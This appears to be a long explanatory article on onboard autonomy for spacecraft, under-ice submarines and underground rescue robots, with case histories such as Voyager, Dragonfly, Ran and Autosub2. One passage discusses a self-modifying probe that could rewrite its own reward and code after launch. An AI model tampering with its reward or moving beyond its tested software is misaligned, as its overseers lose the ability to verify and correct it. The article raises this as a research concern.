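For 49 years the two Voyager probes have survived by following simple rules and relying on engineers for help. In January 2020, Voyager 2 made a planned turn late, which left two high-power systems running at once. Its fault-protection software turned off the science instruments to save power. A radio round trip took about 34 hours, but within days engineers had shut down one of the two systems and switched the instruments back on.

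In July 2023, controllers sent Voyager 2 commands that accidentally pointed its antenna 2 degrees away from Earth, and lost contact. Two weeks later they got a correction through with a high-power transmission from Australia. If that had failed, the probe would probably have recovered in October anyway, because it realigns its antenna with Earth several times a year. This routine works whatever caused the misalignment, so its designers did not have to foresee this particular error.

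In 2024, engineers repaired Voyager 1 after a memory chip failed. The chip had held some of the code that prepares data for transmission, and no other single location in memory had room for all of it. The engineers split the code into pieces, stored them in different places and adjusted them to work together. A general-purpose agent might do this kind of open-ended problem-solving on board. People could do it from Earth because the probe was stable and the repair could wait for months.

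New Horizons had much less time. On 4 July 2015, ten days before it was due to fly past Pluto, its main computer became overloaded while compressing pictures and storing the commands for the flyby. The craft switched to its backup computer and entered safe mode. Signals took about nine hours to travel to the craft and back, yet the team restored normal operations on 7 July, with less than 1% of the planned science lost.

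The same fault during the flyby could have done far more harm. New Horizons passed Pluto at about 14 km per second, so it travelled some 450,000 km in the time a signal took to reach Earth and return. The team had therefore prepared a different response, called encounter mode, for the days around the flyby. If a fault occurred, the craft would try to recover and rejoin its stored timetable instead of waiting for instructions. A second fixed rule was enough because engineers knew in advance that waiting would do harm on those days.

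### Dragonfly's flights over unmapped ground

Dragonfly, a car-sized, nuclear-powered rotorcraft, will explore Saturn's moon Titan. Johns Hopkins APL's *NASA's Dragonfly Clears Key Tests as Titan Rotorcraft Takes Shape* (2026) reports that the team delivered the rotorcraft's fuselage on 29 June 2026 and began installing the other systems two days later. According to Johns Hopkins APL's *Dragonfly Mission Begins Rotorcraft Integration, Testing Stage* (2026), NASA plans to launch Dragonfly in summer 2028, and the trip will take six years.

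A signal between Earth and Titan takes up to 90 minutes each way. Dragonfly must also lower its main antenna and lock it in place before every flight to protect it from vibration, so nobody could steer the craft through that antenna in flight even without the delay.

Perseverance's landing system matched pictures to a map made from orbit, but the existing maps of Titan are too coarse for that. *Preliminary Design of the Dragonfly Navigation Filter* (Schilling, McGee and colleagues, 2023) explains that a craft near the surface also has no stars or useful magnetic field to steer by. It can find north only by sensing Titan's rotation while parked, which takes about 16 times as long as on Earth because Titan turns slowly. In flight it relies on visual odometry, as Perseverance does when driving, and the errors add up in the same way. It therefore stores some pictures as "breadcrumbs" and matches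 new pictures to them when it returns over the same ground.

Those pictures let it explore in small steps:

1. On the first flight, it inspects a new landing area, B, and returns to its starting point, A.
2. On the next flight, it passes over B, inspects a farther area, C, and lands at B.
3. It repeats the pattern from B.

After the first landing, Dragonfly can limit its landings to ground it has already inspected. NASA expects it to fly once every one or two Titan days, and a Titan day lasts about 16 Earth days. That makes roughly 40 to 75 flights over the planned 3.3 years, with at least two weeks between most of them for people to study the data and choose where to go next.

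The craft has to handle trouble in mid-flight by itself. Aerospace America reports that NASA and APL wrote decision trees that determine when it should land immediately, hop to a nearby spot, scout for the next site or return to the last one. One factor in these decisions is how far the craft has already flown towards its safe landing site.

A list like this may be enough, because it only has to cover the possible responses, not every possible cause. Whatever goes wrong, the craft must land in one of a few places. The decision trees could still lead to a bad choice if the craft misjudged its own condition, as Schiaparelli did. The first landing is riskier because the craft will have no previously inspected site. Its parachute descent can last almost two and a half hours, and then it must find safe ground under its own power. Broader reasoning might help it interpret strange terrain, but there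 would be little time to use it, and the task would still be to find a flat, clear spot.

### A lander that runs on batteries

Dragonfly's nuclear power source lets it wait. A lander on Jupiter's moon Europa might not be able to. Under the plan in a 2016 study for NASA, it would have run on battery power for about 20 days on the surface. NASA has dropped its plans for a Europa lander after a decade of development, and Gizmodo's *NASA Pulls the Plug on Europa Lander* reports that the engineers now hope to send the robot to Saturn's moon Enceladus instead.

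A lander on Europa with a 20-day mission could exchange many messages with Earth, even though a radio signal takes 65 to 108 minutes to make the round trip. Gaps in contact are a bigger problem. Europa turns once every 85 hours, so without a relay satellite the lander would lose contact with Earth for about 42 hours at a time. If it entered safe mode at the start of one of these gaps, nearly 9% of its mission would pass before anyone could help. NASA's *Towards Autonomous Surface Missions on Ocean Worlds* gives these delays and blackouts, along with harsh conditions and limited battery life, as reasons such landers need a high degree of autonomy.

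The lander would have to decide where to dig, which instrument to use on each sample and what to do if a tool jammed. Designers would not have to write all the rules by hand. Kim, Warner and colleagues (2025) studied how to choose instruments for Orbilander, a proposed mission to look for life on Enceladus. Before launch, their software works out a policy for choosing the craft's next action based on its measurements and remaining resources. Engineers can validate the whole policy on Earth. The policy made nearly 40% fewer errors in identifying samples than the mission's standard plan.

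That improvement applies to the kinds of sample in the software's model. If Enceladus had a chemistry nobody had thought of, the policy might misclassify it, whereas a general-purpose agent might recognise that the readings did not fit the model and suggest another test.

A general-purpose agent could also improvise with the hardware. In 2021, dust covered the solar panels of NASA's Mars lander InSight, and shaking the panels with their motors had not helped. The team then used the robot arm to trickle sand beside a panel, a method that probably no one would have planned before launch. The wind blew the grains across the panel, and they carried some of the dust away.

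On a 20-day mission, people might not think of a solution in time, so this is an advantage. But much of the benefit would remain if the general model ran on Earth. It could propose a repair within minutes and test it in a simulator, and engineers could check the repair before sending it to the lander. The lander would need such a model on board only when it could neither reach Earth nor do other work in the meantime.

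### A plume that fades before Earth can answer

In *IEEE Spectrum* in 2026, Robert Ambrose, a former NASA roboticist, gave the example of a plume that appears and fades before anyone on Earth can respond. Researchers using the Hubble telescope reported signs of a water plume at Europa in December 2013, but nobody had seen it again by July 2015, according to *Advances in robots needed to explore icy moons* (2015). A plume there that lasted half an hour would end before a picture of it reached Earth.

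A passing spacecraft would have to notice the plume, point its instruments at it and decide which planned observations to drop. Narrow systems already do some of this. In 2010, software on the satellite Earth Observing 1 detected an Icelandic volcano erupting, as TerraDaily's *AI Will Prepare Robots for the Unknown* (2017) recounts. NASA has also demonstrated a program called MEDOS on four spacecraft that study magnetic fields. It detects events by combining several kinds of data, and reports lower confidence when the data conflict or the sensors are poorly calibrated.

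These programs look for events that people have described, and a plume is easy to describe. To catch events that are harder to describe, a craft could look for anything that has changed since the last picture. This rule would raise false alarms, but they need not waste much time. If a camera took a picture every minute and one in a thousand triggered ten minutes of unnecessary observation, the craft would lose about 14 minutes a day.

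A broad detector can therefore be paired with a simple response, such as taking more pictures and saving the data. A general-purpose agent might propose a bolder response, such as flying through the plume to sample it, but a spacecraft can seldom change its orbit enough to reach a new target within half an hour. The agent would help most in judging which of several unfamiliar events should get the remaining memory or battery power.

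### Nine years for an answer

Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system, is 4.37 light-years away. A probe that stopped there and sent Earth a question would get the answer 8.7 years later. A probe that flew past without stopping would wait even longer, because the reply would have to catch up with it. If it moves away from Earth at speed *v* and asks its question at distance *d*, the wait is

**2*d* / (*c* − *v*)**

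where *c* is the speed of light.

| Craft | Speed | Travel time to Alpha Centauri | Wait for an answer after flying past |
|---|---|---|---|
| At Voyager 1's speed | 17 km/s | 77,000 years | 8.7 years |
| At Project Daedalus's speed | 12% of light speed | 36 years | 9.9 years |
| Breakthrough Starshot | 20% of light speed | 22 years | 10.9 years |

Project Daedalus was a 1970s British study of a fusion-powered probe. Breakthrough Starshot, announced in 2016, proposed using lasers to push gram-scale craft with thin sails. At Starshot's speed, a probe would cross a distance equal to the width of Earth's orbit in 83 minutes. If it sent a message to Earth while passing its target star, it would be more than 2 light-years beyond the star when the reply arrived.

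Nobody could supervise an interstellar flyby, but the probe might not need broad reasoning to carry it out. DART's software found a bright dot and steered towards it, and a similar program could find planets and point a camera at them. Whether the probe needs broader reasoning depends on what it is supposed to do on arrival.

Hein and Baxter (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel*, divide probes into four types by their tasks.

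| Type | What it would do |
|---|---|
| Explorer | Carry out a science plan set on Earth, and make spare parts from stored designs |
| Philosopher | Form and test its own hypotheses, and perhaps build more probes from local material |
| Founder | Build habitats, reshape a planet or raise a first generation of colonists |
| Ambassador | Communicate with an alien intelligence on humanity's behalf |

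Hein and Baxter compare probes using a measure of general intelligence that adds up a system's expected success across many environments and goals, weighted by how likely each is. They assume, without demonstrating it, that an Explorer's score falls towards zero as its surroundings become less like the solar system. A program that classifies rocks might fail on an unfamiliar planet, but the laws of motion would be the same there, and a heater would fail in the same way as in the solar system.

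A hypothetical example illustrates how much that assumption matters. Suppose a narrow probe handles 90% of familiar situations correctly and 5% of unfamiliar ones, while a general-purpose agent handles 70% of both. The general-purpose agent does better overall only if more than about 24% of situations are unfamiliar. That share would probably be lower for a flyby with a camera and almost certainly higher for a Founder that had to run a colony.

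Hein and Baxter similarly conclude that most of the uses they consider do not require artificial general intelligence, meaning an AI that matches or exceeds people at a broad range of mental tasks. But they expect the Founder to need more general abilities.

The Philosopher raises another problem if it can rewrite its own code. Hein and Baxter discuss one such design, the Gödel machine, which changes itself only after proving that the change will increase its expected reward. This proof offers no protection if the reward is a poor measure of what people want, and the machine could also rewrite the reward. Hein and Baxter call the safety of such systems an open research question. Also, once the probe had rewritten its code, it would no longer be running the program that was tested before launch.

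### Repair robots and gram-scale craft

A probe has to survive for decades before it can explore anything. If an essential part has a 1% chance of failing each year, it has about a 60% chance of lasting 50 years. With ten such parts and no spares, the chance that all of them last is below 1%. The Project Daedalus probe, designed for a flight of about 50 years to Barnard's Star, would therefore have carried robots called wardens to repair it on the way.

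Engineers could specify in advance how to replace a worn module with a spare. An unexpected fault would need more judgement, and advice from Earth would take longer to arrive with each year of flight. But many faults on a long cruise would leave time to wait for that advice, as Voyager's have. Ten years after launch, a Daedalus probe would be 1.2 light-years away and could get an answer in under three years.

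A powerful onboard AI might not be available for repairs during the cruise. In Hein and Baxter's design, solar cells power the AI, so it stays switched off until the probe nears its target star. A simpler system would have to keep the craft working for most of the flight.

Their AI probe would also have a mass of 260 tonnes, 260 million times that of a one-gram Starshot craft. They assume that human-level AI would need as much computing power as a simulation of the brain, and that computing power per kilogram would grow 100,000-fold by 2050. Even then, the computer would have a mass of 40 tonnes. The solar cells and the radiators that shed its heat would add 100 tonnes each, and everything else would add 20.

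This estimate now looks far too high for useful reasoning, since language models answer scientific questions without simulating a brain, and small ones run on a laptop. But a laptop has about a thousand times the mass of a Starshot craft and uses far more power than the craft could supply. The fastest interstellar craft would therefore be the least able to carry a general-purpose model, at least with foreseeable hardware.

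Engineers could keep improving a larger probe's software after launch and send updates by radio, which travels at light speed and would catch up with the probe. A craft going to Alpha Centauri at 20% of light speed could receive an update sent up to 17 years after launch. Hein and Baxter also consider transmitting a complete AI to a probe that is already there. Dragonfly's team will have six more years to work on its software after launch, but the software must run on the hardware they install before 2028.

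### Power, radiation and a faster processor

Dragonfly will use the RAD750, a radiation-resistant processor that runs just over 400 million instructions per second, according to Space Daily's *A NASA processor now being tested at JPL is performing 500 times* (2026). Schilling and colleagues found that the usual method of tracking many landmarks at once would require too much computation for the processor, so they designed an approximation.

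A language model with 4 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, needs roughly 8 billion operations to produce each token (a word or part of a word). At one operation per instruction, the RAD750 would take about 20 seconds per token, even if it had enough memory to hold the model.

NASA's High Performance Spaceflight Computing processor (HPSC) could remove much of this obstacle. NASA aimed for at least 100 times the performance of current spacecraft computers, and early tests indicate 500 times. Microchip, which makes a commercial version, rates it at up to 2 trillion simple AI operations per second. At that rate, the same model could produce about 250 words or parts of words a second, though reading the model from memory would make the real speed much lower. In August 2026, engineers were still testing whether HPSC could withstand radiation, heat and shock, and NASA had not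 named a mission that would carry it.

Larger models would still need more power than a distant spacecraft has. A single high-end data-centre chip can draw 700 watts, while the kind of nuclear generator that Dragonfly will carry supplies about 110 watts when new. Dragonfly could run such a chip briefly after charging a battery for days, but this would leave less energy for flying and science.

Radiation can cause errors in a spacecraft's computer, as when a cosmic ray flips a 1 in memory to a 0. In *Flight Software at AstroForge*, Gialich gives the example of a healthy spacecraft suddenly registering as unsafe. Error-correcting memory catches many of these flips. A model with billions of stored numbers has more places for errors to occur than a short list of rules, and the effect of any one error is harder to predict.

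### Trials in Earth orbit

AI models have begun to do small jobs in orbit. Astrobee, a free-flying robot on the International Space Station, has run a planning system trained on thousands of earlier routes. The learned model only suggests an initial route, and a conventional program then refines it and enforces every safety constraint (Stanford University, 2025).

In 2026, Gemma 3, a general-purpose Google model that handles both images and text, identified a target in sensor data aboard the satellite YAM-9. Inblix's *AI powers first-ever autonomous Earth observation satellite* (2026) calls this the first time a satellite had identified its target without human analysts. Earth Observing 1 had detected a volcanic eruption 16 years earlier, so the novelty lies more in the kind of model. Operators can describe a target to a general-purpose model in words instead of building a new detector for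 each one. However, the ability to find objects in images does not give the model control over the thrusters.

AstroForge, a Californian company that hopes to mine asteroids, wants to give its AI system, Solo, control of a whole mission. Wall (2026), in *Asteroid-mining company AstroForge to launch world's 1st autonomous space mission in 2027*, reports that the company plans to fly its Autonomy-1 craft "without a single command from the ground" once it separates from the rocket; the craft will send data to Earth but receive nothing back. Solo will run on top of the company's conventional flight software, according to Футуро's *Компанія з видобутку копалин на астероїдах у 2027 році запустить першу у*, a Ukrainian translation of Wall's article.

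Autonomy-1 will stay in Earth orbit, where a signal takes a fraction of a second, so people could supervise it whenever a ground station or relay is in range. AstroForge wants autonomy because controlling a large fleet of probes by hand would be difficult and expensive. NASA gives a partly similar reason for AstroNav, an onboard navigation system due for a test in lunar orbit in late 2027. NASA expects communication networks to become congested as more missions fly.

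AstroForge learned how unreliable a link can be when it lost its Odin probe in 2025. The company's *Odin't* describes how ground-station trouble made the team miss part of its best contact window. About seven hours into the mission, an amateur radio operator in Germany picked up a faint signal. An autonomous probe could have carried on without commands for a while, but it would still have needed power and a working radio.

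Before Autonomy-1, AstroForge plans to try Solo on DeepSpace-2, a 200-kilogram probe bound for an asteroid. Solo will run in shadow mode, making decisions that the spacecraft will not carry out. Aerospace America reports that the flight should take three to nine months, long enough for engineers to compare many of Solo's choices with their own. Engineers may learn more from that comparison than from Autonomy-1 itself. By the formula used for the Onboard Planner, one successful mission would show with 95% confidence only that the chance of failure is below 95%.

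## Vehicles under ice and in the deep ocean

A robot submarine under an Antarctic ice shelf has to return to open water before anyone can help it, whereas a spacecraft in safe mode can wait for a radio signal from Earth. If the submarine stops on the way back, its operators will probably never recover it.

An ice shelf is the floating edge of an ice sheet, typically about 180 metres thick where it meets the sea. Warm water melts it from below, which affects how fast sea level rises. Satellites can observe only the upper surface, so oceanographers study the underside with autonomous underwater vehicles, or AUVs.

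### Radio, sound and optical fibre

Seawater stops radio waves because its dissolved salt conducts electricity. A wave drives small currents in the water, and these turn its energy into heat. Over a distance called the skin depth, the wave loses about 63% of its strength, and it loses the same share of what is left over each further skin depth. In typical seawater, the skin depth in metres is roughly

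**250 / √*f***

where *f* is the frequency in hertz. That gives 25 centimetres at 1 million hertz, in the AM broadcasting band, and 2.5 metres at 10,000 hertz. Lower frequencies reach deeper, but they need huge antennas and carry very little data.

Sound travels much farther underwater than radio or light. Ran, a Swedish research AUV, could exchange acoustic messages with its ship over 2 to 3 km, according to the University of Gothenburg's *Ran*. At that range, an acoustic modem typically carries a few thousand bits a second. That is enough for a position report or a command to stop, but a one-megabyte picture would take nearly half an hour to send at 5,000 bits a second.

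The Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution (WHOI) in Massachusetts designed Nereid UI, a vehicle that trails a lightweight optical fibre up to 20 km long under sea ice. A conventional vehicle on a steel cable has to stay within about 500 metres of the ship. The fibre can carry live video. According to slides from UNOLS, which coordinates the US academic research fleet, pilots can see what the vehicle sees and change its task at once.

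Ran went at most 17 km under the ice, and live supervision of a short visit at that distance may be possible, though awkward and expensive. A survey is harder to supervise because the vehicle runs back and forth for a hundred kilometres or more and would need far more optical fibre, which can snag and break. The British vehicle Autosub3 has gone 55 km in under the ice, well beyond the range of either fibre or acoustic signals.

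### When floating up is fatal

In open water, an AUV in trouble can rise to the surface or settle on the seabed, and send its position from either place. Griffiths and Trembanis (2007), in *Eliciting Expert Judgement for the Probability of AUV Loss*, put the chance of recovering a vehicle stranded under an ice shelf at almost zero. A remotely operated vehicle might retrieve it within the first few hundred metres of the ice edge. Farther in, a recovery team would have to know exactly where it was and drill down to it with hot water.

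Two accidents to vehicles built by the UK's National Oceanography Centre (NOC) show that a vehicle trapped under ice can be harder to recover than one lost in open water. In the Celtic Sea, a faulty navigation sensor sent Autosub3 the wrong way, and it hit the seabed and became tangled in a discarded fishing net. The NOC's *Loss and return of Autosub 3* recounts that the emergency beacon gave the team an estimated position, and another ship collected the vehicle a few weeks later. When the earlier Autosub2 got stuck under an Antarctic ice shelf in 2005, its beacon gave the team a precise location, but they had to abandon it, according to the NOC's *Missing in Action*.

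A fault that is trivial in open water can therefore cause the loss of a vehicle under ice. In 1999, a software bug left Autosub1 circling in the North Sea, at the correct depth, in an oval 125 metres long. The crew found it easily by listening for its acoustic signal. One expert cited by Griffiths and Trembanis put the chance of this bug leading to the loss of the vehicle at 0.1% in open water, 10% under sea ice and 70% under an ice shelf.

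When an autonomous underwater vehicle (AUV) develops a fault under an ice shelf, its only useful fallback is to return to its recovery point. A spacecraft needs power and a stable attitude to survive in safe mode, but an AUV under ice also needs working propulsion, steering and navigation, and the fault may be in any of these.

### Ran's surveys of Dotson Ice Shelf

Between January and March 2022, Ran surveyed the underside of Dotson Ice Shelf in West Antarctica. The University of Gothenburg's *A whole new view on glacier melting in Antarctica* reports that the vehicle travelled over 1,000 km in 27 days and reached 17 km into the cavity. It needed several dives because its batteries lasted at most 36 hours.

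The team prepared for the dives under the ice in stages. Wåhlin, Alley and colleagues (2024), in *Swirls and scoops*, describe three preliminary missions near the seabed, during which Ran used a long-range sonar to estimate how far down the ice reached. The team also used fresh satellite images to find the edge of the shelf and nearby icebergs, and picked safe places to launch and recover the vehicle. Four survey missions followed the same pattern:

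1. Dive straight to the seabed in open water.
2. Follow the seabed into the cavity.
3. Climb towards the ice and map it with an upward-looking sonar, usually from 20 to 80 metres below.
4. Return to the seabed and follow it out.
5. Surface in open water for recovery.

Ran took this indirect route because it navigated by bouncing sound off a solid surface to measure its speed, which was accurate only within 100 metres of the seabed or the ice. In the middle of the cavity it was too far from both. The method also failed at times under deep fractures in the ice, and errors in Ran's recorded position grew to as much as 300 metres before later processing reduced them. The exit from the cavity is many kilometres wide, so an error of that size need not trap a vehicle, but it could bring the vehicle close to ice that the planners meant to avoid.

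Ran's survey produced six maps covering 140 square kilometres, which revealed teardrop-shaped hollows 20 to 300 metres long that nobody had seen before. Ran was sweeping the whole area, so it did not have to identify them as features of interest.

Some AUVs also carry rules for changing a planned track. On one mission in 2009, Autosub3 was to travel 60 km under Pine Island Glacier, 100 metres above the seabed, and turn round when it reached a set position or had to avoid a collision. On a later mission, it turned back when the gap between seabed and ice fell to a set minimum. Such rules let a vehicle enter a cavity of unknown shape, but the vehicle decides only when to turn round.

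*Results of Expert Judgments on the Faults and Risks with Autosub3* (Brito and Griffiths, 2009) reports that Autosub3's collision avoidance failed on the first of these missions and the vehicle struck the ice 55 km from open water. An emergency rule ended the survey, and Autosub3 navigated itself to the meeting point with a damaged nose.

### The disappearance of Ran

Ran returned to Antarctica in 2024 and completed several dives. It did not appear at the meeting point after the last dive planned for the expedition. The crew searched with acoustic equipment, helicopters and drones but found nothing.

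Published sources give different dates for the loss of Ran. A page by the International Thwaites Glacier Collaboration, the research programme Ran was contributing to, gives the first weekend of February. But the university had already announced the loss on Wednesday 31 January. Its announcement, *Underwater unmanned vehicle missing under Doomsday Glacier* (2024), says that Ran disappeared "this weekend", which must mean 27–28 January. The headline also suggests the wrong place. The "Doomsday Glacier" is Thwaites, where Ran had been working earlier that month, but both the collaboration and the university's later account place the loss under Dotson.

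Nobody knows the cause. Anna Wåhlin, who led the project, suspected that Ran "ran into trouble, and then something prevented it from getting out". The vehicle could have become wedged in a fracture, or its motor could have failed.

Wåhlin says experience from over 40 missions under ice had given the team confidence. One loss in about 40 missions suggests a risk of 2.5% per mission, but with so few missions the true figure could be anywhere from well under 1% to about 13%.

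### Autosub2 and the abort command

Autosub2 disappeared on 16 February 2005, on its second mission under an ice shelf. It was 15 km inside the edge of the Fimbul Ice Shelf, beneath 250 metres of ice. By 2007, only one other AUV had tried a mission under an ice shelf, and it did not return from its first.

The Autosub2 inquiry could not examine the lost vehicle, so its members estimated how likely each possible failure was. Strutt (2006), in *Report of the inquiry into the loss of Autosub2 under the Fimbulisen*, gives two equally likely explanations, a loss of power or an abort command. An abort normally sends an Autosub to the surface, which is sensible in the open sea but would pin the vehicle against the ice under a shelf.

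A vehicle can abort a mission without a real emergency. In 2005, a network failure made Autosub3 abort a trial in open water, and later tests found badly crimped joints in its wiring. A group of outside experts estimated an 84% chance of losing the vehicle if the same thing happened under an ice shelf.

For Autosub2, the inquiry traced the probable origin of the failure to these stages:

| Stage | Probability |
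|---|---|
| Manufacture and assembly | 52% |
| Maintenance | 25% |
| Design | 14% |
| Operation | 7% |
| External causes | 1% |

These percentages are estimates based on judgement. Strutt's main technical recommendation, which followed from them, was to pay more attention to connectors and wiring. The report also criticised the team for having no formal procedure for assessing risk, and NOC set out to create one.

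### Nereus, with people at the controls

WHOI's Nereus could dive to the deepest parts of the ocean and work alone, but pilots were controlling it over an optical fibre when it failed in May 2014. It was 9,990 metres down in the Kermadec Trench, northeast of New Zealand, and had just lifted off the seabed when all five camera feeds went black.

The team was not alarmed at first, because the feeds went black at the end of every dive, when the fibre broke or the pilots cut it. According to WHOI's *FAQ* (2014), the crew would then use sound signals to tell the vehicle to drop its weights and float up. This time Nereus did not respond. As a backup, it had wires that dissolved and released the weights after 30 minutes, and again after six hours, without a command. Lookouts waited on deck for the vehicle, but debris from inside its hulls came up instead.

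A team member below deck heard two loud sounds at about the moment the ship lost contact with *Nereus*, followed by a burst of noise like popcorn. Pratt (2014) reports in *R.I.P. Nereus* that the debris pointed to an implosion, probably of one or more of the hollow ceramic spheres that kept the vehicle buoyant. An implosion at that depth happens too fast for a pilot or a program to respond. WHOI's older vehicle ABE probably failed in a similar way when it vanished off Chile on its 222nd dive in March 2010. Its engineers suspected that a glass buoyancy sphere had imploded.

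### From old faults to a survival curve

After losing Autosub2, NOC had to decide whether to send Autosub3 under Pine Island Glacier in 2009. Too few AUVs had gone under ice shelves to give a useful loss rate. But Autosub3 had a long record of faults in open water. None had caused the loss of the vehicle, and the question was how many would have done so under ice.

In *Eliciting Expert Judgment on the Probability of Loss of an AUV* (2008), Brito, Griffiths and Trembranis asked experts from outside NOC to assess 63 of these faults. For each fault, the experts estimated the probability of losing the vehicle in open water, near a coast, under sea ice and under an ice shelf, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers averaged the estimates, giving more weight to confident ones. The median was 1.8% in open water and 17% under an ice shelf.

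They then combined the averages with the distance each mission had covered. Suppose a fault appears at 30 km, the experts give it a 50% chance of being fatal, and 20 missions have gone at least that far. The estimated chance of surviving beyond 30 km falls by a factor of 1 − 0.5/20, or 0.975. In general, the chance of surviving to distance *r* is the product, over all faults that occurred before *r*, of

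**1 − *p*/*n***

where *p* is the probability that the fault is fatal and *n* is the number of missions still running at that distance. This is a version of the Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use to estimate how long patients survive.

The result is a staircase that drops at each fault. To compare any two distances, Brito and Griffiths fitted a smooth curve to it. After the collision in 2009, they updated the curve to

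**S(*x*) = exp[−(*x*/3055)<sup>0.5716</sup>]**

where *x* is the distance in kilometres. Because the exponent is less than 1, the risk per kilometre falls as the mission goes on. Many faults show up early, so operators can reduce the risk by first running the vehicle in open water, where they can still recover it. If it survives this monitored stretch, they send it under the ice.

| Distance | Chance of survival |
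|---|---|
| 48 km | 91.1% |
| 100 km | 86.8% |
| 148 km | 83.8% |

Without monitoring, a 100 km mission has a 13.2% chance of losing the vehicle. If the vehicle has survived the first 48 km, its chance of reaching 100 km is 0.868/0.911, or 95.3%, which leaves a 4.7% risk of loss. Brito and Griffiths report a risk of about 5% for each of two further missions and 9% for the pair.

Those figures may be too low. Brito and Griffiths describe the missions as covering 100 km under the ice, but the 5% figure matches a total distance of 100 km that includes the monitored stretch. If Autosub3 travelled 48 km in open water and then 100 km under the ice, the same curve gives a risk of about 8% per mission (1 − 0.838/0.911) and 15% for the pair.

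NOC's director approved both missions, and Autosub3 returned from both. Over the whole campaign it covered 510 km under the ice.

### How much risk to accept

Before the campaign, the director had set the highest acceptable chance of loss at 10% to 23%, depending on how much science the missions would deliver. NOC could accept a risk that would be unacceptable for a passenger aircraft because it derived the limits from what the vehicle cost to buy, run and replace. No one was on board or nearby, as on most deep-sea missions. WHOI had insured Nereus, put the cost of replacing it at 3.1 million dollars, and reported no injuries.

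When an AUV fails to return, its data is also lost, because acoustic links are too slow to transmit detailed maps during the dive. Ran's team had hoped to repeat its 2022 surveys to measure how the ice had changed, but managed only one repeat dive under Dotson. Wåhlin still thought losing Ran this way was better than letting it gather dust in a garage.

The first risk estimates for Autosub3 far exceeded the director's limits. Even for the easiest plan, the estimated risk was 26% based on the more optimistic experts' judgments and 56% based on the more pessimistic ones, against a limit of 10%. The team redesigned a faulty steering actuator and removed its failures from the record. It then calculated that bringing the risk down to the limit would require a monitored stretch of 28 km for the easiest plan and 48 km for the hardest.

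This procedure made the director's decision explicit and each step open to challenge. But the numbers are less reliable than they look, because the experts disagreed widely. Their average ratings for faults under an ice shelf ranged from 7% to 39%. For one fault, in which the vehicle headed in an uncontrolled direction, individual estimates ranged from 1% to 90%. The campaign's success doesn't show who was right either, since a vehicle with a 50% chance of loss would survive half of such campaigns.

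The method also starts from faults the vehicle has already had, so it could not include a kind of trap under the ice that nobody had encountered. Griffiths and Trembanis acknowledge that environmental risk is poorly understood and rarely quantified. Chen (2023) has since proposed further methods for estimating mission risk and basing an AUV's decisions on it in harsh waters.

### What better judgement could have changed

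No decision by the vehicle could have saved Nereus, and probably none could have saved ABE. There is perhaps an even chance that Autosub2 aborted its mission rather than lost power. If it did abort, it might have returned by ignoring the abort command, provided the fault that triggered the abort had left the motor and steering working. This would have required only a simple rule to turn back instead of floating up while under ice. There is too little evidence to say whether a different decision could have saved Ran.

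Hardware also caused much of the trouble on missions that vehicles survived. Griffiths, Millard and colleagues (2001), in *On the Reliability of the Autosub Autonomous Underwater Vehicle*, found that failures were rarely related to autonomy and were typical of complex marine equipment. Mechanical problems were the largest group of Autosub3's faults, at about 30%.

Better judgement might have caught several of the faults on record. On one mission, someone had set up Autosub3's upward-looking sonar as if it pointed down, so the vehicle tracked the sea surface instead of the seabed and its navigation was out by a factor of 1.5. On another, it unexpectedly switched into a mode for homing in on a beacon and set off north. Its settings would have kept it on that heading indefinitely, but the ship chased it, which would have been impossible under an ice shelf, and stopped it with an acoustic command.

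Simple checks could deal with each of these. The vehicle could compare its sonar with its depth gauge, leave homing mode after two minutes, and turn back if it keeps passing the same point. As with the landers that crashed, a more general program might manage without such a list, and here it would often have time to reason. An AUV cruising at 2 metres per second covers only 120 metres in a minute, and it can circle while it works out what has happened. Broad reasoning is therefore better suited to work under an ice shelf than to a landing, though it could not help a vehicle with a dead battery.

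Ran's successor will have some help of this kind. The University of Gothenburg's *Replacement for lost AUV Ran is on its way* announces that Ran II, paid for by a donation and insurance money, will have better navigation and "more robust decision support for emergencies". The manufacturer, Kongsberg, is due to deliver it this winter. The emergency software addresses what Wåhlin suspects happened to Ran, but the cause is unknown, so nobody can tell whether the software would have prevented the loss.

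Better judgement could also improve the science. In 2009, Autosub3 discovered a ridge about 300 metres high beneath Pine Island Glacier, and scientists asked for two more missions to study it. A vehicle that could recognise the ridge might have followed it immediately. According to the survival curve, after a monitored stretch of 48 km, one 200 km run under the ice has a 13.5% risk of loss, compared with 15.5% for two 100 km runs. The vehicle could reduce the risk further by skipping ice that looked uninteresting and so travelling less, but such a vehicle might have skipped the area where Ran found the teardrops.

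## Robots underground and in disasters

A robot in a mine can lose contact as completely as a vehicle under an ice shelf, because rock blocks radio and a few bends in a tunnel may cut the link. But the robot can usually stop without being lost for good, and it can drop radio relays as it goes. Its designers can therefore make it better at working alone, keep it in contact with people, or combine the two.

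Eight teams had to strike that balance in the final of the Subterranean Challenge, a robot competition that the US defence research agency DARPA ran from 2018 to 2021. DARPA (2021) wanted robots to help soldiers and rescuers explore underground places too dangerous, dark or deep for people.

### Forty objects in an hour

The DARPA Subterranean Challenge cost 82 million dollars and drew 20 teams from 11 countries, according to *CERBERUS in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (Tranzatto, Miki and colleagues, 2022). Teams searched mine tunnels in 2019 and, in 2020, a nuclear power plant that had never gone into service. A third round, in natural caves, was cancelled because of the pandemic. The final, held in a Kentucky cavern in September 2021, combined all three kinds of terrain.

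Each team had 60 minutes to find 40 objects, or "artefacts". These included backpacks, phones, helmets, rooms filled with gas and mannequins representing survivors. A team scored a point for each object it named correctly and located to within 5 metres. It could submit only 45 reports, which limited guessing. DARPA also installed smoke machines and obstacles that closed a passage after a robot had gone through.

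Only one person on each team, the human supervisor, could communicate with the robots once they had entered the course. This was a staffing limit, not a physical one. Kaufmann (2022) contrasts it with traditional exploration missions, in which a team of operators and scientists controls one rover. The physical limit came from the rock, which cut robots off from the base station at the entrance as they went deeper. Teams scored nothing for an object until a report of it reached the station.

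### How CERBERUS explored

The winning team, CERBERUS, was an international group of universities and companies. It relied mainly on four ANYmal robots, which walk on four legs and weigh 55 kilograms each. The team's technical report, *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (2022), explains how each robot chose where to go:

1. Build a 3D map of the surroundings from laser measurements.
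2. Scatter random points through the open space nearby, and connect those that the robot could walk between. There had to be ground underneath, and it could not be too steep.
3. Find the shortest route to each point.
4. Estimate how much unseen space the sensors would cover along each route, and take the route that covers the most.
5. If no nearby route leads to anything new, walk back to an unexplored opening seen earlier.

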